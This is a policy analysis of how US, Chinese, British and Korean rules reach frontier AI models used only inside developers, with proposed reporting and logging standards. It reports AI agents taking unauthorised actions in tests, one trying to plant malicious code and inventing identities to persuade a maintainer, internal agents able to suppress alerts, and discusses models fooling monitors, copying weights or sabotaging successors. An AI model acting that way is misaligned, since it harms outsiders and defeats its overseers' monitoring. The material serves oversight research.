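The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S.2938) would place a much stronger duty on developers that train advanced AI systems, which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would create a programme in the Department of Energy to test these systems, and every covered developer would have to take part. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill in the US Senate on 29 September 2025.

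The broad definition of a covered developer includes anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce, and it applies once the developer takes steps to start a training run. There is no revenue threshold, so a well-funded laboratory with no sales would have to participate, although California's heavier duties would not cover it. A small company that substantially modified someone else's frontier model might also have to participate.

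On request, a developer would have to give the department the materials its programme needs, which could include the system's code, training data and weights. This is far more than a summary of risk from internal use. With the weights, federal testers could run the model and compare its behaviour with what the developer had told them. The programme would also use teams of attackers to look for "scheming", which the bill defines as deceiving the people who design or operate a system.

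A developer could not deploy a system unless it had met these duties, and the fine for breaking either rule would be at least $1 million a day. But S.2938 defines "deploy" as providing access "outside the custody of the developer". Giving a model to the developer's own staff is not deployment, so the ban would never affect a firm that releases nothing. The duty to participate would still apply, because it doesn't depend on deployment. The U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a Senate bill, defined "deploy" in almost the same words.

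The bill doesn't require developers to register, announce new models or keep records of internal use, all of which would help the department use its power. It defines an "adverse AI incident" broadly enough to include a system that merely deviates from its operators' rules, which would cover the takeover of OpenAI's package service in June 2026. But developers would not have to report such incidents, and the department would only estimate how likely they were.

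Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) noted that the bill provides no new money. It also argued that requiring developers to hand over information or face a penalty amounts to regulation in practice, even though the bill gives the Energy Department no formal regulatory powers. That seems right for developers the department knows about. Collecting weights would also create a new target for thieves. The department has long guarded nuclear secrets, but it would need secure computers and specialist staff to test models this large.

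According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the bill's latest action was its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### How the example firm could break the bill's rules unnoticed

If S.2938 became law, it would clearly cover the example firm's model. The firm might argue that a purely internal tool is not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", but that argument would be weak because its teams in New York and Dublin use a model built in California. A firm with all its staff and servers in one state could make this argument more plausibly.

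If the firm doesn't disclose the model, no launch will reveal it either. The department might still write to every big AI company, including this one, and ask whether it had trained a covered system. But only covered developers have a duty to answer, so the firm could decide that it wasn't one and ignore the letter. Kwon and Casper described this circular problem.

The firm could also cooperate partially, submitting an older frontier model for testing without mentioning the newer one its engineers use every day. Officials would see a developer taking part in the programme and would have no reason to request the weights of a model they didn't know existed. A false written answer would be riskier than silence, since knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime.

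The fine itself is large enough to deter. The firm takes in about $5.5 million a day, so a fine of $1 million a day would be 18% of its revenue, or $365 million over a year. Even a 1% chance of paying it for a full year would make the expected penalty $3.65 million, more than three times the most California can fine a firm for a single violation of its framework.

S.2938 is less clear about when the fine would start. It doesn't explain what a developer must do to "participate", and the programme's first task is to "offer" testing. A firm's lawyers could argue that the firm can't refuse an offer it hasn't received, and that it broke no rule until the department asked for something. A short clause would remove that argument by requiring every covered developer to notify the department within, say, 30 days of starting a training run.

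The bill does suggest a way to find such firms. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including proposals for automated monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. Such monitoring might let officials detect a large training run from the chips it used, as the cluster reports of 2023 might have done. But Congress would have to pass another law to act on the proposals.

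### A House bill that mentions internal use

The 22 July 2026 draft of Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* is closer to the state laws. It would require large developers to publish a framework explaining how they decide whether to release a model and whether to "internally utilize" it. The draft omits the undefined word "extensively", which limits the corresponding passage in California's law.

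| | S.2938 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Anyone who builds, owns or substantially modifies a system above 10^26 operations | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years |
| Evidence about internal models | Code, data and weights, if the Energy Department requests them | A published framework that covers decisions on internal use |
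| Loss of control without injury | Counts as an adverse incident, for testing purposes | Counts as a critical safety incident |
| Outside checks | Government testing | A yearly independent audit; licensed assessors for the very largest developers |

The spending test could exempt the example firm. Its engineers cost $1 million a working day, or about $750 million over three years at 250 working days a year. Even if all of that pay counted as AI development, adding $100 million for computation would bring the total to only $850 million. The firm would then need neither a framework nor an audit, although its model is well above the computation threshold. Outsiders couldn't check the figure without knowing how the firm's accountants divided engineers' time between AI and other work.

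### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The FTC can question a company without first showing that a frontier AI law covers it. The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It can issue a civil investigative demand, a type of subpoena, to anyone it believes has relevant information. Recipients may have to provide documents, written answers or testimony. If one refuses, the FTC must ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

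On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that it had begun before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the attack made the matter more urgent. The week before, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had suggested that developers should be liable if they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that result in hacks.

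The FTC sent the formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that each was more than 50 pages long and that the FTC sought documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to make senior executives testify. FKKS's *FTC investigates possible ChatGPT harms* described an earlier FTC demand to OpenAI that concentrated on advertising and other public claims about its products, so the questions about incidents considerably extend what the FTC had asked before.

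Those questions cover at least some internal use, because the incidents that prompted the alarm involved unreleased models under test. They could also produce evidence that a firm can leave out of its own periodic summaries. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the breach. A demand for internal documents can turn up such emails.

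Ordinary internal use is harder for the FTC to reach. The topics Curi lists don't include which models staff use or what permissions those models have. The inquiry is about harm to consumers, and if the example firm has never mentioned its model in public, it has made no claim that the FTC could test for deception. The FTC could also call a practice unfair if it caused people substantial harm that they couldn't reasonably avoid, as when an escaped agent misuses their accounts. If a model quietly disabled the firm's own monitoring, that would probably not qualify as unfair.

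Under section 6(b) of its founding statute, the FTC can also order companies to explain their business even when it doesn't suspect a violation. In January 2024 it used this power to ask Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their investments and partnerships. The FTC could use a similar order to ask every large AI company which unreleased models its staff use. This may be the best existing federal tool for the purpose, although the agency would still have to choose which companies to ask.

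Reuters reported that the FTC also planned to question METR, an outside evaluator. An evaluator's records would let officials check what a developer tells them. But developers might share less with evaluators if they expect the government to subpoena the results. Developers can usually decline to share anything now.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September, the day before the FTC confirmed its inquiry, Trump announced an agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised to set up "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess them, and create a board committee to review the results, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The agreement is separate from an executive order Trump signed the same day, which replaces the term "artificial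 intelligence" in government use (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

The controls are supposed to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems. These promises cover risks inside the firm as well as released products. But the auditors' reports go to the company's own board. The terms, as Duball and Rugaber and colleagues describe them, don't require a company to send those reports to the government, publish them or reveal which models its staff use.

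Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Duball noted that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. The FTC might be able to, since a company that publicly promises an audit and doesn't get one may be deceiving its customers. The commitments would need to be more precise for that to work. Duball reported in October that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had acknowledged that the companies would have to make them more specific.

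Some dates followed on 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have held a board committee meeting to review its compliance.

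DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, writes that a task force led by Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, is shaping the government's relationship with developers. Curi reported that a new Super Intelligence Force took a tougher step in early October, announcing that all companies must immediately report and fix incidents, after what the force called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems. Curi named Ferguson as a co-chair of the force and did not mention Clayton.

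An immediate reporting deadline is stricter than any state's. But a federal body can compel companies to report only if a law gives it that power, and Curi mentions neither such a law nor a definition of an incident. The definition matters, as the dispute over California's fourth category of incident shows.

The accord's advantage is speed. Six companies agreed to outside audits within months, while S.2938 spent more than a year in committee and Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028. But the accord doesn't cover companies that didn't sign, including the example firm.

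### Reporting how AI builds AI

In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta wrote that this would give the federal government a closer look at AI's role in that work. The requirement would depend on what a firm does with a model, so it would apply whether or not the firm released it. It would also replace some of the patchy, voluntary disclosure that Toner and colleagues described.

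Officials could learn a good deal about the example firm from such a report if they asked the right questions: whether an automated copy of the model can edit the code that runs its training, how often a person approves those edits, and how much of the firm's computation goes to experiments the model designed. Neither a New York disclosure statement nor a California summary has to include any of these facts.

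The obvious objection is that reporting could expose trade secrets. A developer's methods of automating research may be worth more to a rival than anything in a risk assessment, and a government that collected them from every leading company would hold an unusually valuable set of secrets. Reporting totals and permissions, but not methods, would reduce that risk.

Choosing good measures would be harder. A company whose AI writes 90% of its code may not do research ten times faster, because its staff may still spend most of their time choosing experiments and checking results. Officials who received only the percentage could easily overestimate the change, or miss a more important one, such as a model that writes little code but selects which experiments to run.

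### Whether federal law would displace the state duties

Federal statutes and the regulations they authorise can preempt, or override, state law, but a voluntary accord or an FTC investigation can't. The developers that signed the accord must therefore still send California their summaries and register in New York.

S.2938 doesn't mention state law. A court might still find that it displaced a state rule if a company couldn't obey both, or if the state rule obstructed the federal programme. That seems unlikely, because a developer can give its weights to the Energy Department and a summary to Cal OES without conflict. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to receive some federal reports, so states could get information from the federal government even if Congress replaced their reporting rules.

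In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. Duball mentions a later push to preempt state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but his order could not repeal them. Duball wrote that by the end of September 2026 Trump still opposed federal legislation and Congress was at an impasse.

All three states may accept federal incident reporting in place of their own. The Super Intelligence Force's demand for immediate notice might therefore eventually qualify in California, if it is defined and given legal backing. California could then stop receiving its own incident reports while still receiving summaries of risk from internal use.

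A single federal law would spare developers some duplicate filings, as Londono argued. But replacing the state laws with S.2938 as written would remove the Energy Department's easiest ways to learn which firms to ask for information: New York's list of registered developers and the frameworks that California makes companies publish. S.2938 has no equivalent of either, and it does not protect employees who report that their firm is missing from the programme.

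## China, the United Kingdom and South Korea: public-facing rules, voluntary access and compute thresholds

China's rules for generative AI expressly exclude organisations that do not offer such services to the public. The United Kingdom has no frontier AI law, and its officials test unreleased models only when developers agree. South Korea uses the American threshold of 10^26 operations, but its safety duties fall on "AI business operators", a term that may not include a firm that uses its model only internally.

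### China: the exclusion in Article 2

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures on generative AI. The Library of Congress' *China* (2023) describes them as rules for services offered to the public in mainland China. Under Article 2, the rules do not apply where companies, research institutes and similar bodies "research, develop, and use" generative AI but have not provided it to the mainland public (translation from AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*).

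This limit seems deliberate. The April 2023 version, in AGORA's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, applied to research, development and use as well as to public services. The draft's Chinese wording can also be read as covering development only when it leads to a public service, so the final text may have clarified the scope more than narrowed it. Either way, a Chinese developer can use a model internally for years without having any obligations to the regulator under these rules.

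China's filing and inspection rules also apply only to services, so a firm does not have to file anything for a model it does not offer as one. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. Under the rules on algorithms, it must file within ten working days of the service starting. Officials inspecting a generative AI service can require the provider to explain its training data and how its algorithm works.

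The Measures apply to the use of generative AI to serve the public. If a company has both a public chatbot and a stronger model that only its staff use, the more natural reading is that the Measures cover the chatbot but not the internal model. A strict official might argue that the company had lost the exclusion altogether because it had provided a service to the public.

### The planned law and life-cycle standards

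On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, said the government would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law. It would also write safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The agency had also promised faster progress on the law in July, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). China still had no national AI statute in November. Zhejiang University had published a proposed text in October, but as an academic suggestion, not a government bill.

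A life cycle begins with development, so the new standards could apply to a model before anyone outside the firm has used it. That would be a real change from Article 2, but it is too early to say whether it will happen, because the press reports summarised in AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) give neither a text nor a starting date. Many Chinese standards are also only recommendations. Even a compulsory standard might set out how developers must test a model without requiring them to disclose that it exists.

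### Other ways for the Chinese state to find out

Chinese officials can probably learn more than the Interim Measures alone would let them. Rules in force since November 2025 require companies that run computer networks to report serious cybersecurity incidents, most of them within four hours. The duty to report depends on the damage, not on whether the system serves the public, so if an internal model took over a company's servers and did enough harm, the company would have to report it.

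Regulators might also learn about internal systems through ethics review, which suits those systems better than the filing rules do because it applies to research. Chinese organisations that do ethically sensitive AI research must set up review committees and register them with the state. According to *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (闫, 2026), the industry ministry said in August 2026 that it was organising cities to carry out AI ethics reviews. But the committee usually belongs to the company, and registering it doesn't give officials a list of models.

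The state also invests in AI companies, and a large shareholder can ask questions that a regulator can't. The security services have even broader powers. A 2017 law requires organisations to assist national intelligence work, whether or not any AI rule covers them. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that in September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks.

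Outsiders can't tell how often officials use these channels to ask about unreleased models. What the security ministry learns may never reach the internet regulator. In July, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) described a state-led safety benchmark, which will help only with models the testers can access.

### The United Kingdom: testing by agreement

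Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in November 2023, has some of the best access to unreleased models of any public institution, but no legal right to that access. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a written answer to Parliament by Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, described AISI's testing before and after release as a "voluntary collaboration" with developers. AISI had tested more than 30 models by then.

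Narayan told the Business and Trade Committee on 8 July 2026 that AISI had evaluated all the recent core frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. He agreed when Charlie Maynard, an MP on the committee, said that Britain could not stop those models from being released. Both statements are recorded in the committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026).

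Maynard also doubted how thorough the tests were. He said AISI had been unable to verify how well the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked, and had produced only interim results on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing period was short. Narayan disputed the suggestion that AISI had not evaluated the models, and offered to send the committee more detail. Neither man could settle the point in public. In January, a member had asked which developers gave access, and Narayan had replied that the government offers no running commentary on testing (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

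The US government has a similar arrangement through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, CAISI has run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers give it versions with reduced safeguards.

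That last detail matters for internal use because staff often work with such versions too. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 122 AISI test runs in late July, with internet access on and the developers' hacking filters off. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried unsuccessfully to slip malicious code into a real open-source project, and invented online identities to win over one of its maintainers. Tests on the filtered public version would probably have revealed less.

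### How far the access extends to internal use

Developers normally arrange these tests because they are about to release a model, so nothing prompts a company to contact AISI about a model it never plans to release. Even when a test takes place, the results show only what the model can do in AISI's environment, not which permissions it has inside the company or what it has done with them.

The one sign of deeper access came in July 2026, when AISI published early lessons from attacking developers' internal monitors, the systems meant to catch a model misbehaving. An official who learns that a monitor is easy to fool knows something about internal risk that no model test would reveal. But without the monitor's logs, she can't tell whether a model has already fooled it.

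Agreements can also cover joint research. Google DeepMind (2025) announced a partnership with AISI that includes work on AI's economic effects. Such projects may help civil servants better understand how a company works, but the company chooses the subject.

### Mythos 5.1 and the case for a law

Narayan defended voluntary access on the grounds that it worked. He told the committee that, as far as he knew, no country outside the United States had obtained unreleased models by law, and that AISI had got them because developers valued its skill. He did not rule out legislation, but thought any change should be judged by whether it improved access. He had said in February, in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), that he saw no reason to change AISI's design.

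The argument looked weaker within two months, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without giving it to AISI first, although similar American organisations had received it. It was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the Financial Times. The company gave no public reason. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before, so its access now varied by company.

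In July, the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) reported the researchers' warning to MPs, which concerned access to the most advanced AI systems. The June export order that cut off the EU's cybersecurity agency had already shown that access could depend on the US government as well as on the developer.

A British statute would not have helped there, and it might have damaged relations with companies that lose little by leaving AISI out. Narayan pointed out that none of the three companies is incorporated in Britain or trains its models there. But in February he had told the human rights committee that many of the staff behind Google's Gemini models work at King's Cross in London. If they use unreleased models there, some of the internal use that matters takes place in Britain, where a law could apply to it. Such a law would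 have to cover agents together with their tools and permissions, and eWeek noted that any testing requirement would face the choice of whether to cover them.

No such law is close. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which set out the government's planned bills, contained no AI bill (Jones, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*, 2026). According to DLA Piper's *UK* (2026), the government preferred to deal with AI through reforms to particular sectors, including powers to let firms test products under relaxed rules. Narayan's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written answer from April, gave the principle that regulators should oversee most AI "at the point of use". This approach suits a bank that uses AI to assess loans, but it is less helpful with a developer whose model rewrites its own training code, because no sector regulator is responsible for that.

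### South Korea: a threshold and a definition

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that officials called the act's safety duties for the most powerful systems a world first. That is true only of national laws, since the EU and California already had such duties in force.

South Korea's AI Basic Act imposes safety duties on operators of AI systems trained with at least 10^26 operations. Operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They must then report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT, as Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains. A life-cycle duty seems well suited to internal models because it covers the months before release.

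*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, a technology-policy institute in Washington, called compute thresholds blunt and the reporting too focused on process, and argued for oversight based on how systems perform. The criticism is fair for a released product, which anyone can test. But officials cannot measure an internal model's performance until they know it exists, and they could learn that from a report triggered by a compute threshold.

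But the duties bind only an "AI business operator". Article 2 defines this as an organisation that develops AI *and provides it*, or one that uses another operator's AI to provide products or services. A company that develops a model and gives it only to its own engineers arguably falls outside this definition. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* summarises the term more broadly, as any entity in business related to the AI industry, which would seem to include almost every developer.

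Other parts of the Act support that reading. The Act defines users as people who receive an AI product or service. Its duty to notify people in advance applies to businesses that intend to provide a product or service, as Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* notes. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises American companies to check their compliance before launching in Korea, a step that does not arise for a model used only internally.

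The answer may be different for a company that also sells AI. Selling a chatbot makes the company an operator, and the safety article covers an operator's systems above the threshold without repeating the condition that the operator provide them to others. On a literal reading, the company would have to manage and report the risks of its internal model because it sells a chatbot. The company could reply that the duty was meant for systems with users to protect. The ministry could settle the matter in its guidance, though a court could later disagree. *Challenges in Korea's AI Framework Act* says the ministry has already "recalibrated" the Act through rulemaking.

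### The ministry's powers and the grace period

Article 40 gives the ministry stronger powers than Cal OES has. If the ministry finds or suspects a breach of the safety duties, or receives a complaint, it can order an operator to hand over material and can send officials into the operator's offices to examine records. It can then order the operator to stop or correct the breach.

These powers and the duties both depend on the definition of an operator, so a firm that says it isn't one can dispute the ministry's right to enter as well as its own duty to report. This is the circular problem Kwon and Casper described. An employee's complaint would give the ministry a reason to investigate, but would not settle whether the firm was covered.

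South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. A developer that neglects its safety duties faces the fine only if it ignores an order to correct the problem. The ministry has promised a grace period on fines of at least a year, during which it will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of rights. For most of 2026, a developer that did not report an internal model therefore faced almost no legal risk.

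### The example firm in Shenzhen, London and Seoul

Suppose the example firm moved its head office to each country in turn, but its engineers kept using the same model, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, in the same way. The firm's duties would depend more on what it sells than on what the model can do.

| What the firm offers outsiders | China | United Kingdom | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | No filing under the Interim Measures | No duty to tell AISI | Probably not an operator, so no safety report |
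| A public chatbot built on a smaller model | Probably a filing for the chatbot only | No duty to tell AISI | An operator, which arguably must report on the internal model too |
| The internal model, as a public service | A security assessment and filing | AISI may ask to test it, and the firm may refuse | A safety report to the ministry |

The firm's lawyers would have the easiest job in Shenzhen, because they could find their answer in one sentence of Article 2. Officials there would have to learn about the model from an incident, an investor or the security services.

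In London, AISI could ask the firm to cooperate but could do nothing more if it declined. The firm might well agree, because expert testers could find flaws that its own staff had missed, and it would get free advice from people with access to classified intelligence. The data-protection regulator can compel answers about personal data, so it could ask what the firm had trained the model on, but it has no general power to ask what the model is allowed to do.

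In South Korea, the outcome would depend on whether any of the products that bring in the firm's $2 billion use AI. If one did, the ministry could reasonably argue that the firm owed it a safety report on the internal model. If the firm refused, the maximum fine the ministry could eventually impose would equal a little over five minutes of the firm's revenue.

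## Two proposed standards for reports and records on internal use

A developer that wants to tell a regulator about its internal models gets little guidance from the law. California, New York and Illinois require a summary of any assessments the developer has made, and an EU Model Report need only include a description of how the developer has used the model. In April 2026 two groups of researchers proposed more precise standards.

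*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 questions for developers to answer. Maheshwari and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy designed a full risk report meant to satisfy the California, New York and EU rules at once.

Both standards cover some models that customers can also use. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does "privileged tasks", such as AI research or the testing of other models. Maheshwari and colleagues include a released model only if staff have a stronger version, wider access or weaker safety filters. The broader scope would make reports longer, but it seems better because the damage a coding agent could do to a firm's training systems doesn't depend on whether the firm also sells the model.

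### Fifteen questions in four categories

The table gives examples from each of the categories that Charnock and colleagues use.

| Category | Example questions | Benefit of an answer | Risk | How to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models score on tests of AI research? What share of the computation for running models in-house goes to them? | Early warning that AI research is speeding up | Rivals learn of a new model and race to match it | Publish after a short delay; give only rounded figures, or tell only regulators |
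| Usage | How long do models work without human steering? What share of changes to the training system does a human expert review? | Shows how far an error could spread | Reveals how the firm works; invites criticism if oversight is thin | Publish a broad summary and give trusted outsiders the details |
| Safety mitigations | What monitors are in place? Has the firm tried to get a model to fool them? | Outside experts can find weaknesses | Attackers or misbehaving models learn how to avoid the monitors | Publish training methods, but send details of monitors through secure channels |
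| Governance | Which uses does the firm forbid? Who has access? | Shows whether the firm has considered the main dangers | Exposes weak rules, which rivals may cite to excuse their own | Let outsiders review the rules in confidence |

Most of these remedies keep sensitive answers from the public. Charnock and colleagues admit that this can't protect a firm from a regulator who finds its practices alarming. That risk doesn't justify withholding the answers, because regulators most need to know about alarming practices.

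If a firm won't answer all 15 questions, Charnock and colleagues would start with four: which worrying behaviours it monitors for and how it would respond to them, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones, what safeguards it has, and what share of changes to its training system a human expert reviews. That share is probably the most useful answer, because a regulator can compare it from one quarter to the next. Charnock and colleagues accept that firms may prefer to give it only to regulators.

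The questions don't cover when staff began using each model. Charnock and colleagues considered asking how many internal models were active and for how long, but gave this lower priority. A dated list of models should be a regulator's first priority, because she can use it to decide what else to ask about. The list should also add little to the cost of reporting. Charnock and colleagues expect much of that cost to come from drawing up an inventory of internal models, so a firm that answers their questions will already have most of the list.

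### Means, motive and opportunity

Maheshwari and colleagues organise their report around two threats. The first is that a model may do harm on its own initiative, for example by copying its weights out of the company or sabotaging the training of its successor. The second is that an employee or contractor may misuse, steal or tamper with a model. For each threat, the firm examines means, motive and opportunity.

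| | Autonomous misbehaviour by AI | Insider misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Scores on tests of hacking, persuasion and AI research; ability to hide its reasoning | How much more the model helps with weapons or cyberattacks than public models do |
| Motive | Behaviour when it appears to be unwatched; cheating on tasks; signs of deception in its internal workings | Background checks; breaches of security rules; number of staff flagged as a concern |
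| Opportunity | Permissions; how much of its code goes into use without human review; how often monitors catch planted misbehaviour | Number of people at each level of access, including access to versions without safety filters; logging of their use |

Serious harm requires means, motive and opportunity, so a firm could argue that a model is safe because it lacks one of them. Maheshwari and colleagues want evidence on all three in case one argument fails. Evidence that a model lacks the means will weaken as models improve. Evidence that it lacks the opportunity is strongest when the firm regularly attacks its own controls. They expect motive to matter most in the long run, although it is hard to measure because a model may only pretend to share its developer's aims.

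Firms would send the insider section only to regulators, in a separate annex, because a description of vetting and monitoring would help a dishonest employee. The section on AI misbehaviour could appear, with redactions, in a public summary. When choosing what to redact, firms should also consider that a misbehaving model might read the summary.

The firm must use this evidence to write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. In a discussion on the Redwood Research blog, one participant worried that writing a safety case pushes researchers to argue that a model is safe. Another doubted that calling the document a risk report would make them more candid. Maheshwari and colleagues partly address the first concern by requiring the firm to present the strongest arguments against its own conclusion.

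The proposed test for acceptable risk is easier to criticise. A firm need only argue that its internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of public AI systems and other available tools. This makes the firm's task manageable, but the test allows more risk whenever any company releases a more dangerous model.

### A one-page report for the example firm

The report below combines entries from both standards. It covers the last quarter of the year, and the example firm's staff began using the model on 5 October. The figures are invented.

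| Entry | What the firm writes | Can a regulator check it? | Record needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, in use since 5 October | Yes | Training logs; register of model versions |
| Ability | Solves 70% of a sample of the firm's own coding tasks | Partly; she would have to rerun the test on the same version | Test files; a stored copy of the model |
| Uses | Coding and research in California, New York and Dublin | Yes | Logs of internal use |
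| Access | 300 engineers, 12 of whom can use a version without refusals | Yes | Access lists, including old ones |
| Permissions | One automated copy may edit training code | Yes | History of permission changes |
| Autonomy | The longest run without human steering lasted 19 hours | Yes | Logs of internal use |
| Human review | A person approved 1,840 of 2,000 changes to training code | Partly; an approval doesn't show that anyone read the change carefully | Code history |
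| Monitoring | The monitor caught 45 of 50 planted attacks | Partly; real misbehaviour may be subtler | Test files; monitor settings |
| Incidents | Three, none serious | Partly; nobody can file an incident that nobody noticed | Alerts and incident files |
| Motive | No sign that the model pursues goals of its own | No; tests give only indirect evidence | Test results |
| Insider risk (confidential annex) | Two employees broke security rules | Partly; privacy law may limit what she can see | Security files |
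| Omitted | No trial of help with biological weapons, because the model does no better than public models on virology tests | Partly; she can check the scores | Test results |

The entries that a regulator can fully check describe how the firm has set up and used the model. She can check much less of the evidence about whether the model is safe. She would still learn far more from the facts she can check than from a two-paragraph summary, and some of them are cause for concern on their own. For example, if an automated copy of the model can edit training code, she should ask about it even if the firm calls the risk low.

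She can check a sample instead of reading everything. The firm reports that a person approved 92% of the changes to its training code. A random sample of 50 changes should contain about four without approval if that is true, and about 15 if the real figure is 70%. She could therefore detect a large exaggeration in an afternoon, as long as the code history is complete and unaltered.

### The records behind the report

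Logs of internal use should record each request, the person or program that made it, the model's response and the commands it ran. They are of little use without a register of model versions, because an official who finds a strange action needs to know which version took it. A permission history shows whether that version was allowed to take the action. An incident file should contain the original alert, what staff found and, if they didn't tell a regulator, the reason. Recording the reason would let someone review a manager's decision that the event wasn't reportable.

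Neither proposal sets a period for keeping these records. In a survey, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asks whether developers keep logs for at least 30 days. Thirty days is too short for a quarterly report, because the logs for roughly the first two months of the quarter would be gone by the day the report arrived. The first signs of trouble before the Hugging Face breach appeared on 8 May 2026. A firm that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost its record of them on 7 June, more than a month before the attack.

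Keeping full logs for six months would cover the quarter and leave three months for questions. Version registers, permission histories and incident files take up little space, so firms could keep them for five years, which is how long California already requires firms to keep unredacted versions of the documents they publish.

Security staff need to read the logs, and auditors and regulators need a right to inspect them, perhaps on the firm's premises so that no copies leave the building. The models and the staff who use them should not be able to change the logs. OpenAI's disclosure in October that internal agents could suppress alerts shows why firms must keep the logs on a system the agents can't reach.

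### The case for logging all internal use

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, argued for logging in *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*. AI companies use unreleased models to write security-critical code and to analyse safety tests. After reviewing public materials, he worried that most of this work went unmonitored. He advised readers to assume that a company can't see all its internal use unless it specifically says otherwise.

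Adler compared AI developers to biology laboratories. A car maker can test a faulty prototype on its own grounds without endangering pedestrians, but a laboratory that studies a pathogen must control its air pressure or the pathogen may escape. A model that helps write the security code meant to contain it could escape in a similar way. The Hugging Face breach later supported his main point, that tests inside a company can harm outsiders.

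At a minimum, he wanted companies to log all internal use of frontier models, analyse the logs for signs of scheming and follow up on anything worrying. He thought that as models improve, companies would probably also need systems that can intervene while a model is working.

Storing the records costs less than following up on alerts. If each of the example firm's 300 engineers generated 40 megabytes of text a day with the model, the total would be 12 gigabytes a day, or about 4.4 terabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. If the firm ran 20,000 harmless sessions a month and its monitor wrongly flagged 1% of them, staff would have to examine 200 false alarms a month.

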